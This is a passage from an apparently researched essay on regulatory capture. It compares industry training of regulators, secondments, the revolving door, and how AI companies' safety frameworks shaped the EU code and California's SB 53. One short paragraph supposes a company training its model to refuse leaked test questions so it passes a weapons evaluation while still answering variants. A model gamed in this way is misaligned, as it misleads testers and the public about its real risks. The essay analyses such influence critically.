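Companies paid for IMMPACT, where participants discussed the standards the companies' drugs would have to meet. The FDA pays for the site tours itself, and pending decisions are not discussed on them. It announced in *Training Program for Regulatory Project Managers; Information Available to Industry* (2023) that the tours would continue.

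The rules don't remove every source of bias. The programme aims to show staff how drug development looks from industry's side, and a company with a badly run plant is unlikely to volunteer. After several tours, a project manager might think the average factory is better than it is. The programme's stated goals are first-hand experience and shared information, so the FDA could meet them without knowing whether the visits had made anyone better at their job.

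### Purdue, the police and the medical boards

Purdue Pharma made OxyContin, the top-selling opioid painkiller in the United States. The company's *Our Strong Track Record* (2018) describes training and educational materials on drug abuse and diversion, which is the movement of prescription drugs into illegal use. In 2003 Purdue created RxPATROL, a national database of pharmacy thefts for police and pharmacists, which had more than 13,600 registered users by 2018. Purdue also funded kits of naloxone, which can reverse an opioid overdose, and training for front-line officers in how to use them. According to BenefitsPRO's *Purdue Pharma's latest opioid PR move* (2018), some programmes that benefited from the company's donations said they hadn't known where the money came from.

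Much of this was useful. Naloxone saves lives whoever pays for it, and pharmacists need protection from robbers. But even an accurate database of thefts leaves out patients who became addicted to pills that a doctor prescribed and a pharmacist sold legally. A detective who learned about opioids mainly from such material would probably think of thieves and dealers long before wondering how the manufacturer had promoted the drug.

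We don't know whether any detective did think this way, because user numbers measure only exposure. Local police would rarely investigate a drug company's marketing anyway. If the training distorted their priorities, it more likely led them to focus too much on street crime and too little on doctors who prescribed recklessly.

State medical boards had more direct influence over Purdue's sales. They license and discipline doctors, so they help decide how freely doctors can prescribe opioids without risking their careers. The boards are represented by the Federation of State Medical Boards. Its foundation asked Purdue for money to print and distribute *Responsible Opioid Prescribing*, a guide for doctors, and received $100,000, according to InfluenceWatch. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Drugmakers fought domino effect of Washington opioid limits* reports that drugmakers as a group paid $825,000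 to distribute the book in dozens of states.

By 2013, boards in at least 35 states had adopted the federation's guidelines, which some doctors thought too lax. These adoptions are much more closely tied to regulators' decisions than the number of people who use a database, because a board can apply its guidelines whenever someone complains about a doctor. But they don't show that the companies' money led boards to adopt lax rules. The companies were paying to distribute a book, and boards had reason to follow their own federation's advice anyway.

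Lisa Robin, the federation's chief advocacy officer, told the newspaper that the guidelines reflected the best practices of the time. The federation has since updated both the guidelines and the book, and no longer takes money from drug companies. Many people outside the industry shared the federation's view. In 2012 Gil Kerlikowske, who ran the White House drug policy office, publicly praised the book's second edition. This support makes it less likely that the boards were knowingly doing the companies a favour. But the companies may still have influenced the boards, since they had helped to spread the advice that by then seemed like common sense.

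The industry used other methods when lawmakers were about to make a decision. When the Washington state legislature considered opioid limits in 2010, drugmakers relied on lobbyists and political contributions. Purdue spent more than $62,500 on lobbying there that year, after spending almost nothing before. A researcher comparing states with and without drugmaker-funded books would therefore need to account for lobbying, which may have taken place in the same states at the same time.

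### Cigarette companies teach customs officers about smuggling

Tobacco companies offer to help governments catch smugglers. According to the Global Tobacco Index's *A response to tobacco industry illicit trade*, about 19 governments have worked with the industry through formal agreements, joint enforcement operations or training, despite a World Health Organization treaty that restricts such contact. Campaigners against the industry produce the index. Its count combines all three kinds of cooperation, so fewer than 19 governments may have accepted training.

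Tobacco companies have practical knowledge to offer because they are well placed to tell a real pack of cigarettes from a fake. But they also have a long-standing conflict of interest. Tobacco Tactics' *Illicit Tobacco Trade* describes leaked documents from the 1990s showing that multinational companies had deliberately smuggled their own cigarettes.

Counterfeit packs take sales from the company whose brand they copy, but the manufacturer has already made its money on genuine packs that are smuggled, though the government may lose the tax. A company that trains customs officers therefore has good reason to teach them to recognise counterfeits, and less reason to teach them to ask how thousands of genuine packs left its supply chain. Officers could become very good at spotting counterfeits without learning to ask that question.

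The conflict is clearest in track and trace, where every pack carries a code. When customs officers seize genuine packs, they can use the codes to find out which factory made them and which distributor last bought them legally. If packs from one distributor keep turning up on the black market, the manufacturer has to explain why it is still supplying that distributor. Whoever controls the codes can make the packs easier or harder to trace.

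The tobacco industry promoted its own tracking system, Codentify. Public-health researchers who examined the campaign for it found that tobacco companies had funded conferences, training and research, as well as international police and anti-corruption organisations. In their view, this spending helped the industry capture regulation by building a network of organisations that supported its misleading account of smuggling. They advised governments to assume that tobacco companies want to control tracking systems to avoid scrutiny and pay less tax.

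That is stronger evidence of the companies' aims than of how the training affected the officers who took it. The companies also paid for other things, and a government that favoured Codentify might have been influenced by a conference speaker, a police organisation or its own finance ministry. The researchers' conclusion is about the whole campaign and doesn't separate out the effect of the training.

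The companies' public message also covers tax policy, as well as catching criminals. On its page *Illegal tobacco trade*, BAT, the maker of Lucky Strike, says it works with authorities on enforcement and informs regulators about the effects of illegal trade. It also says that governments must have "workable tax regimes" that do not encourage smuggling. Tax does affect smuggling, so this is a reasonable subject for a lesson. But a cigarette maker teaching customs officers is likely to say more about the dangers of high taxes than about the smokers who quit because of them.

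### Inspectors who had nobody else to ask

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was the government agency that regulated offshore drilling. The national commission that investigated the disaster reported that MMS inspectors were poorly trained and relied on companies to explain their equipment.

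The teaching took place on the job, when an inspector asked a company employee what a piece of equipment did, so companies didn't need to organise courses or pay for hotels. The answer might be honest and accurate, but an inspector without independent training had no good way to tell.

Companies also made many important drilling decisions without agency review, according to the commission's section on regulatory failures, reproduced in Landowner Law's *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The rules did not require a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a well to check whether oil or gas is getting in past the seal at the bottom. The people on the rig did run this test but misread the result, which the commission called a major contributor to the blowout. There were also no detailed rules for testing the cement that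 sealed the well.

Better-trained inspectors would not necessarily have prevented the disaster. Even an inspector who understood the test perfectly would have had no rule requiring BP to run it or specifying how to interpret it. The training gap probably mattered more earlier, because an agency needs engineers who understand a test before it can see that the test should be compulsory. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill did not hold the agency solely responsible for the gaps in the rules. Its chapter on what happened at the well, *But, who cares, it's done, end of story*, also describes an overall failure of management.

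The agency was still short of expertise after the blowout. Four or five employees in Houston oversaw BP's work, and one of them missed key meetings of the company's engineers despite working 80 hours a week, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). A federal employee told the commission's staff that BP and the wider industry had ten times the agency's expertise in containing a deepwater leak. In June 2010 the interior secretary abolished the agency and gave its functions to a new bureau, according to the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*.

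### How the cases compare

Purdue has two rows in the table because police and medical boards make very different decisions. The FDA's site tours are there for contrast.

| Case | Who taught, and who paid | Did the content serve the company's interests? | Were other teachers available? | Can anyone trace a decision to the teaching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition officials | University professors; donors included Google, Amazon and Qualcomm | Partly: the professors' published views suited the funders | Yes | No |
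| Pain-drug trials (IMMPACT) | Academics, companies and officials together; the companies paid | Yes: the trial design saves companies time and money | Yes, including academics at the meetings | Partly: reporters linked the meetings to a trial design |
| Purdue and the police | Purdue, or programmes it funded | Partly: the focus was on theft and misuse | Probably | No |
| Purdue and the medical boards | The boards' federation; drugmakers paid to distribute its book | Yes: permissive rules meant more sales | Yes: some doctors objected to the guidelines | Partly: at least 35 states adopted the guidelines, but perhaps not because of the money |
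| Customs officers and tobacco | Tobacco companies | Yes: attention to counterfeits protects their sales | Yes, though companies funded some of them | No: training was one part of a campaign |
| Offshore oil inspectors | Company staff on the rigs; nobody paid for a course | Not clear | Too few | No: the rules didn't require the crucial test |
| FDA site tours | Companies; the FDA paid for travel | Partly: staff saw industry's side | Yes | No |

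These five cases can't show how often such teaching does harm, because they aren't typical. Most of them became public because someone obtained private emails, a watchdog investigated or a rig exploded. The news would rarely cover a company that taught an inspector something true and useful, or one that quietly persuaded an agency to ignore a danger.

These cases suggest that a company's commercial interest is a poor guide to whether a lesson is harmful. Naloxone training was good publicity for Purdue and could also save the life of someone who had overdosed. How officials use a lesson seems to matter more. The pain-trial meetings and the prescribing guidelines come closest to linking lessons to decisions, and both involved a written standard. Like a toolkit, a standard can affect the work of officials who never met the company.

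For AI, this makes a meeting's topics more important than its length or the hospitality provided. A two-hour discussion about which failures a safety test should count could matter a great deal, even if the company pays for nothing.

The oil inspectors' experience suggests that simply excluding companies from training would be a mistake. Nobody knew the equipment on a rig better than the people who ran it, and inspectors would have known even less if they could not ask them questions. The agency needed its own engineers who could recognise a wrong answer, but it had trouble hiring the best ones because oil companies paid more.

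## What happens when companies lend staff to government?

An agency that can't afford to hire the experts it needs may be able to borrow them from a company. Unlike a course, a secondment moves knowledge in both directions. The borrowed expert can influence decisions while in government and later use what they learned there to help the company.

Governments have borrowed staff from accountancy firms and banks for much longer than from AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from finance.

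### The accountants who helped with tax law

In 2013 Britain's four largest accountancy firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) were earning about £2 billion a year from tax work in the UK. They also lent staff to the Treasury to advise on new tax laws. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise public spending, worried that some of these staff then helped clients use the same laws to pay less tax, and described them as "poacher, turned gamekeeper, turned poacher again" (UK Parliament, *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance*, 2013).

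The best-known example concerned the patent box, a lower tax rate on profits from patents that the government introduced to encourage innovation. At a hearing in January 2013, the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, said that a KPMG employee had been a lead policy adviser at the Treasury while it developed the scheme. He had since joined a KPMG team that did patent box work, according to Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support*. The Independent reported that Hodge had also seen evidence that KPMG named him in a sales brochure about using the new law to cut tax bills.

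The committee's report quoted a KPMG brochure that offered help with the "preparation of defendable expense allocation". Suppose a company pays 10 percent tax on its patent profits and 21 percent on the rest. If it can justify moving £10 million of expenses from its patent business to its other business, it pays £1 million more tax on patent profits and £2.1 million less on the rest, which saves £1.1 million. An adviser who knows how the Treasury expected companies to divide their expenses is therefore worth paying for, even if every claim is legal.

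KPMG had also lent the Treasury a manager, Robert Edwards, who managed changes to the tax rules for offshore companies from 2010 to 2012. After he returned to KPMG, a journalist posing as a tax consultant phoned him. Edwards confirmed that a British multinational could save tax by borrowing money in Britain and placing it in a finance company in a tax haven, according to Private Eye's *Tax, Lies and Videotape*.

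The firms denied wrongdoing. Jane McCormick, KPMG's head of tax, told the committee that the patent box was attracting business to Britain, as Parliament had intended, and that companies needed help with its complicated rules. The secondee, Jonathan Bridges, denied looking for loopholes for clients, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms*. Officials supported the firms. A director-general at HMRC, the tax authority, said it brought in very few people and that senior officials directed them closely. The Treasury called the idea that government shouldn't work with business "totally absurd", according to Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’*.

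The four firms lent the Treasury only eight people between 2012 and 2014, which Taxation's *Treasury figures cast doubt on PAC claims* (2015) treated as evidence against the committee. But a headcount is a poor measure of influence when one person can be the lead adviser on a law. KPMG supplied only one of the eight, although its secondees had featured most prominently in the controversy.

The firms also said their secondees gave technical advice and never decided policy. The committee replied that few MPs are tax experts, so Parliament depends on people like the secondees to explain what a rule will do. When the people making a decision don't understand the subject, as is often the case with AI, advising them comes close to deciding policy.

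No one showed that a secondee had made a rule more generous to KPMG's clients. Working groups of large companies had also advised on the patent box and the offshore rules, and ministers openly wanted a competitive tax system, so the Treasury might have written much the same laws without KPMG's help. There is much better evidence that the firm benefited afterwards. Some of it came from McCormick, who said in a statement that secondees returned with a very good grasp of what Parliament intended and how the rules would apply, which left KPMG "well placed to help our clients". Deloitte received no fee for lending someone to the Office of Tax Simplification, but a firm can benefit from an unpaid secondment if the employee comes back more valuable.

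The government did need help. The Office of Tax Simplification had fewer than six full-time staff. HMRC had 65 specialists in transfer pricing, while the four firms had 250. Transfer prices are the prices that parts of a multinational charge one another, and they affect where it pays tax. Hodge wanted a code of conduct to ban tax advisers from advising on a law and then selling advice about it. In its report, the committee asked for a milder code that set out how firms should manage the conflict of interest.

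### Forty-one secondments without company names

The public can judge these conflicts only if it knows which companies are lending staff. In 2025 the Treasury released that information for the previous year. It showed that a lobbyist for the financial services industry had worked inside the department, and that every secondment from outside government came from a financial or professional services company. In 2026 the journalist Adam Ramsay asked for the same information again, and the Treasury refused (Ramsay 2026, *Treasury hiding which businesses are placing staff inside it*).

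The Treasury did say that 41 people had joined it on secondment between October 2025 and September 2026, and that 33 had gone out. It argued that full details of individual secondments would be personal data. That could be a fair concern if a small firm had sent only one person, because naming the firm might identify them. It's a less convincing reason to withhold every company's name, especially as the Treasury had released the names a year earlier. Ramsay has appealed.

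A member of the House of Lords obtained more detail by asking about sectors. On 4 December 2026, the Treasury answered that 20 of the inward secondees came from the financial sector, two from industrial companies and none from charities or other non-governmental organisations, according to UK Parliament's *Treasury* (2026). Finance therefore supplied about half of the 41. The question covered only four sectors, so the origins of the other 19 are not given, though some may have come from other public bodies.

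A ministry that handles banking and taxes has good reason to borrow staff from banks. But the Treasury borrowed nobody from charities that year, and a bank employee who underestimates a danger to customers would be easier to correct if someone from a consumer charity worked in the same office. Secondees must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity and honesty, according to Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026), but an honest secondee can still share their industry's usual assumptions.

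The figures don't show what any of the 41 worked on. A banker who helps the Treasury manage its own finances raises much less concern than one who helps write rules for banks. For AI secondments, a useful disclosure would include the lending company, the secondee's project, and whether the project could affect that company. It wouldn't need to include the secondee's name.

### Secrets that leaked from a tax consultation

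The British accountants faced criticism for advising clients on laws that were already public, but staff at PwC's Australian firm used confidential information about laws that the government was still preparing. The Australian Treasury had consulted Peter Collins, a partner who led the firm's international tax work, about new rules to stop multinationals from avoiding tax. Collins was not a secondee, but he had the kind of access to government plans that a secondee often has.

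Collins signed a confidentiality agreement in December 2013 and then passed information from the consultations to colleagues in Australia and overseas. They used it to help clients sidestep a law that took effect in January 2016. The Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023) estimates that this put 180 million Australian dollars of tax at risk each year. PwC earned at least 2.5 million dollars from the first round of the work, so the tax at risk each year was about 72 times the firm's known earnings from that round.

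By April 2016, the tax office had noticed companies trying to avoid the new law. It demanded documents from the large accountancy firms, and PwC resisted with thousands of claims of legal privilege. The tax office didn't find hints in the documents that Collins had broken his promise until the end of 2017. Secrecy rules stopped it from sharing the details with the Treasury, although it did express general concerns. In February 2018, Collins signed his third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury.

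The police received some of the documents the next month. After about a year, they and the tax office concluded that there wasn't enough evidence for a formal investigation. In December 2022, nine years after Collins signed the first agreement, the regulator of tax advisers published its decision to end his registration and bar him from reapplying for two years.

PwC later gave the Senate committee the names of 63 current or former partners and staff who had received at least one email containing confidential information about the law. It pointed out that receiving an email didn't prove wrongdoing, and that recipients couldn't tell from the email alone that anyone had broken a confidence. This is a reasonable defence of the recipients, but it also shows that confidential information is hard to contain once it reaches a firm, because colleagues can use it without knowing it is confidential.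 In May 2023 PwC's acting chief executive apologised, and the firm stood down nine partners. The Treasury asked the police to consider a criminal investigation.

An AI company could gain from similar leaks even if its employee never tried to weaken a rule. An employee lent to a testing agency might learn which questions the agency will use to check whether models help people make weapons. If the company then trained its next model to refuse those questions, the model could pass the test and still answer slightly different ones. The employee might also see a rival's unreleased model or learn which company the agency plans to inspect.

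The confidentiality agreements gave the Australian authorities grounds to punish Collins, but they didn't prevent the leak. The tax office detected it only by using its power to demand the company's internal documents and patiently reading thousands of pages. An AI agency that borrows staff but lacks similar powers might never discover a leak.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Officials who hope to leave for industry have a reason to please possible employers, much as secondees have a reason to please the company they will return to. Researchers have far more data on this movement between government and the industries it regulates, often called the revolving door, than on secondments. Their results differ from one agency to another.

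*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, by Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), followed 336 trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. A lawyer who wants a private job might go easy on the law firms that could hire them, or might be tougher, because winning hard cases shows the skill that law firms pay for.

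Overall, the results fit the second explanation better. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. Law firms that had hired several former SEC lawyers did not get milder treatment. However, there was some evidence that lawyers were less strict in their last year before leaving for private practice, according to Governance Intelligence's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties*.

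An average can hide a change like that. Suppose a lawyer wins a heavy penalty in 60 percent of cases in each of five years, then in 48 percent in the sixth and last year. If the number of cases is the same every year, the average is 58 percent, close to the usual 60. But a company whose case came up in the sixth year would have been noticeably less likely to face a heavy penalty.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that this kind of study may miss the revolving door's subtler effects. For example, data on cases that reached court can't show which investigations were never opened. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why lawyers who hoped to leave would have been tougher in the cases they did bring.

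Patent examiners seem to behave differently. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later work for firms whose applications they used to judge. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them.

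Later patents cited the extra patents less often than others, which suggests lower quality, and the extra patents gave their owners broader rights, according to the abstract of *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*. This is evidence against a harmless explanation, in which examiners take jobs at firms they admire and those firms submit better inventions. In that case, the extra patents should have been at least as good as the others. The leniency was also strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions, and admiration for a firm's inventions would be unlikely to rise and fall with the job market.

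These two agencies may differ because of what employers can see. A trial lawyer wins difficult cases in public, so toughness impresses potential employers. An examiner who correctly rejects a weak application is unlikely to impress the firm that submitted it. Seniority may matter too. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a review of this research, cites work suggesting that the movement of SEC division heads may expose the agency to cultural bias, even though the evidence on its trial lawyers is mostly reassuring.

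An AI safety tester could resemble either the lawyer or the examiner. AI companies pay people to find dangerous faults in their own models, so a government tester who exposes a serious fault might improve their chances of a job. But if testers mostly decide in private whether a company's safety report is good enough, a lenient tester may make more friends. Publishing the tests and their results would inform the public and also let testers build a reputation for being thorough.

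A secondee already has a job in industry, so they don't have to impress anyone to get one. But their employer can consider how they behaved in government when deciding whether to promote them. The patent study may therefore understate the risk for secondees whose decisions affect their own employer, and it provides little evidence about those whose work is unrelated to their employer.

### AI staff on loan

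The closest AI equivalents vary in who pays, what ties the person keeps to a company, and whether the person works on rules that affect that company. In December 2025 the US government announced the Tech Force, a plan to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for up to two years. Agencies pay their salaries. Most positions were for people early in their careers, who would be ordinary federal employees with no company job to return to. But partner companies, which included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, could also put forward managers who would take leave from their jobs.

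A manager on leave may still own company shares and expect to go back. US law generally lets federal employees keep their shares, but bars them from working on a matter that would directly affect their own finances, or those of an organisation they have arranged to work for, unless they get a waiver or qualify for an exemption. The managers' assignments therefore matter more than their numbers. Someone from OpenAI who repairs a benefits website poses little danger to AI oversight, but would have a serious conflict of interest if they helped to choose the government's chatbot.

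Members of the US Army's Detachment 201 stay even closer to their companies. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They kept their outside jobs, and so had a financial interest in the industry while advising the Army on technology.

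The Army said it would keep the four out of decisions about their own companies. That should prevent the most obvious abuse, but an adviser can help an employer without discussing any contract. If an executive persuades generals that every unit needs AI agents, every company that sells agents benefits. The detachment exists to help the Army use technology, so its work is closer to training officials to use AI than to training them to oversee it. Its officers don't write rules for AI companies, although their advice could affect what the Army buys.

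In Britain, Meta has paid for AI specialists to work in government without lending its own employees. It gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to fund fellows who would spend a year in government building open-source tools, starting in January 2026. Meta had an interest in which technology the fellows used, because it was then giving away its Llama models and wanted others to build on them. But the fellows' job was to make software for public services, not to regulate Meta. Anthropic's placement of its own engineers at the Government Digital Service is closer to a secondment.

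The government institutes that test AI models have more power over the companies' reputations. The best-known people who joined them from AI companies were permanent hires. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, had led research at OpenAI before founding a nonprofit. The EU's AI Office can take experts on secondment, but they normally come from member states' governments.

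Staff whom a government hires, rather than borrows, have no employer waiting for them to return. But they may still own shares they earned at a previous company, which could be worth far more than a government salary. A tester who owns shares in a company shouldn't help decide whether its model is safe. Yet the institutes need people who have built such models, and excluding everyone who has ever held shares would rule out many of the best candidates.

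### Fellows who work for lawmakers

Fellowships in the US Congress bring people closer to the making of AI rules than most of these placements do. An outside organisation pays each fellow to work in a lawmaker's office, where they may brief the lawmaker, prepare questions for hearings and help draft bills. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices.

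The companies funded the fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society that has run congressional fellowships for decades. The fellows' conflict of interest came from who paid their salaries, since they were not on leave from the companies and had no jobs there to return to. Routing the money through the society should have made it difficult for the companies to pressure the fellows directly. But the companies were still paying for staff in offices that were considering how to regulate them, and a senator who relied on a fellow for technical advice might not have had another expert to ask.

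Philanthropists also pay for fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people with technical knowledge in Congress and federal agencies. One of its main funders has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

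The foundation has long paid for work on catastrophic risks from AI. If its money influenced fellows' priorities, they might worry more about an AI-assisted biological attack than about fraud or discrimination. This bias could lead to stricter rules, whereas people usually expect industry funding to lead to looser ones. Some critics argue that strict rules would also protect the largest AI companies from smaller rivals, which is how George Stigler expected regulation to work.

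Horizon may attract people who were already worried about catastrophe. To tell whether the program changes fellows' views, a researcher would need to know what they believed when they applied, and compare them with similar applicants who narrowly missed out. Lawmakers also choose which fellows to take, so an office that picks someone worried about biological weapons may already have been planning to work on that issue.

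### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Leaving government for an AI company is different from secondment, even if critics use the same language about both. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Mistral hadn't lent him to the ministry, and he had no duty to return to government. The worries about such moves are that officials may favour a future employer while in office, and may use their contacts and inside knowledge after they leave.

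Matt Clifford's case is more complicated because his public and private jobs overlapped. Clifford wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk scientific research with public money. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he planned to keep the ARIA job.

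ARIA doesn't regulate Anthropic, but it can fund research that helps or harms AI companies and can form partnerships with them. The science minister, Chris McDonald, told MPs in a letter that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed restrictions with him in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay out of any decision that could benefit Anthropic, and he couldn't let Anthropic use information from ARIA to its advantage.

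Clifford's new job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the government with questions, and on 6 September Clifford decided to leave ARIA. He said he didn't want his Anthropic role to become a distraction. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. After he resigned, Onwurah said questions about the conflict of interest remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

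McDonald let Clifford stay as interim chair until 6 November, so he held both roles for about nine weeks. The minister's letter sets out a longer list of restrictions for this period. Clifford had to stay out of discussions, as well as decisions, that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. He couldn't see papers about possible partnerships with the company, and ARIA couldn't agree any such partnership while he remained. The agency also had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the restrictions.

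The ban on partnerships was the easiest rule to enforce, because anyone could see whether ARIA had signed one, but it meant ARIA had to turn down even a useful project with a leading AI company. The other rules were harder to apply. If ARIA were considering a large grant for cheaper computer chips, for example, every AI company might benefit. Someone would then have to decide whether Anthropic's share was "disproportionate", and Clifford would know more about Anthropic's plans than the officials checking him.

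Recusal works best when a conflict covers a few decisions identifiable in advance. A chair helps set an agency's priorities, which affect many later decisions, and he can't forget what he has heard in meetings. If he left every discussion that touched on AI, he would miss much of a modern research agency's work.

The ARIA rules also covered only part of what made Clifford useful to Anthropic. His knowledge of British AI policy, and of the people who make it, would have been just as valuable if he had left ARIA on the day he accepted the job. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy*, Darling (2026) argues that British start-ups now have to compete with a superbly connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. This is a critic's opinion, and McDonald's letter doesn't identify any ARIA decision that favoured Anthropic.

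An agency knows about a secondee's conflict of interest from the first day and can choose their work accordingly, but it may not find out that an official is considering another job until the official has decided to take it. The restrictions on Clifford date from August, after he had told officials what he intended to do, so they couldn't cover any decision he made at ARIA while he was still considering the job.

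## Do company tests and toolkits set how officials judge AI risk?

A company can influence an agency without placing anyone inside it if the agency relies on the company's own risk measurements. Banking regulators built such measurements into their rules in the 2000s, and economists later compared them with actual outcomes. AI rules are now partly similar. California and the European Union both require companies to manage the worst dangers of their most advanced models, but let each company choose most of the thresholds at which a model counts as too dangerous.

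### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank needs capital, which is roughly its shareholders' own money, to absorb losses when borrowers don't repay. In 1988, regulators from the largest economies agreed in Basel that a bank would need at least €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a business, however risky the business was. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let a bank with an approved statistical model estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The bank then used the estimate in the regulators' formula to calculate how much capital it needed.

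Suppose a bank lends €100 million to businesses that each have a 1.5 percent chance of defaulting. With typical values for the rest of the formula, it must hold about €8.4 million of capital. If its model puts the chance at 1 percent, the requirement falls to €7.4 million, and at 0.5 percent it falls to €5.6 million. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital, so an optimistic model is worth money to them. Regulators had to approve the models, but the banks' staff had built them and knew them better.

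In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied the results using records of individual loans in Germany. Banks there moved to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the models with loans still under the simpler rules. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates.

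The financial crisis could have made any forecast from calmer years look too low. But the banks also charged higher interest on loans they made under the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their models estimated. Behn and colleagues conclude that banks used the rule to lower their capital requirements. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they add that the banks' overall credit risk rose, the opposite of what regulators had intended, and recommend simpler, more transparent rules. Regulators kept the models but later limited how much capital a bank could save by using them.

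Borrowers default often enough for researchers to notice when a bank's model underestimates the risk of default. Nobody has a similar record of biological attacks planned with AI, so a company's overly lenient safety tests could go uncorrected for years. Banking regulators also wrote the formula themselves and left only the estimates to the banks, whereas AI companies were the first to publish detailed lists of AI's dangers, with matching thresholds and tests.

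### From company policies to law

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to add protections as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three set thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's 2025 version, for example, a model reached the "high" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help making a known biological or chemical weapon.

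Governments were setting up their own testing institutes at the same time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 AI companies to promise to publish safety frameworks. Legal duties came later, under the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

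| Date | Source | Main dangers | Who decides when a model is too dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | Catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons; AI that acts on its own | Anthropic |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | Weapons and hacking; harm to society; loss of control | The institute tests; companies decide |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; AI that acts on its own | OpenAI |
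| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | AI that acts on its own; biological threats; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Google DeepMind |
| Late 2024 | US AI Safety Institute's first joint tests with the UK | Biology; hacking; software and AI development | The institutes test; companies decide |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | OpenAI |
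| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Weapons, as in OpenAI's 2023 list; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Companies propose risk levels; the AI Office can challenge them |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | The same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI without human oversight; AI that evades control | Companies set and publish thresholds |

Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control carried over from the companies' policies into law, as did the idea of a company writing its own framework. Governments also added provisions of their own. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Both SB 53 and the EU code require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities.

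The EU code includes manipulation as a risk, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger three months before the code came out. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework afterwards, that September. The timing doesn't prove that the code led to Google's change, but companies can evidently follow governments as well as lead them.

Companies also keep revising their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The company is then changing the standard it is legally held to, although the new threshold may be better.

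No company framework in the table sets a threshold for discrimination or lost jobs, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code lists them among its main dangers. People in the industry had already thought of such risks. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind published a list of language model risks that included discrimination, inequality and damage to the quality of work.

Companies do pay attention to discrimination elsewhere. In *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents that seven AI developers published between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start, while weapons and cyberattacks gained attention over the last two years. The documents contained little about addiction or about people losing skills because they rely on AI. The search didn't cover jobs, and it counted a topic even if the company only discussed it. So a company may measure bias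 carefully without promising to withhold a model that shows too much of it.

### Would governments have worried about the same dangers anyway?

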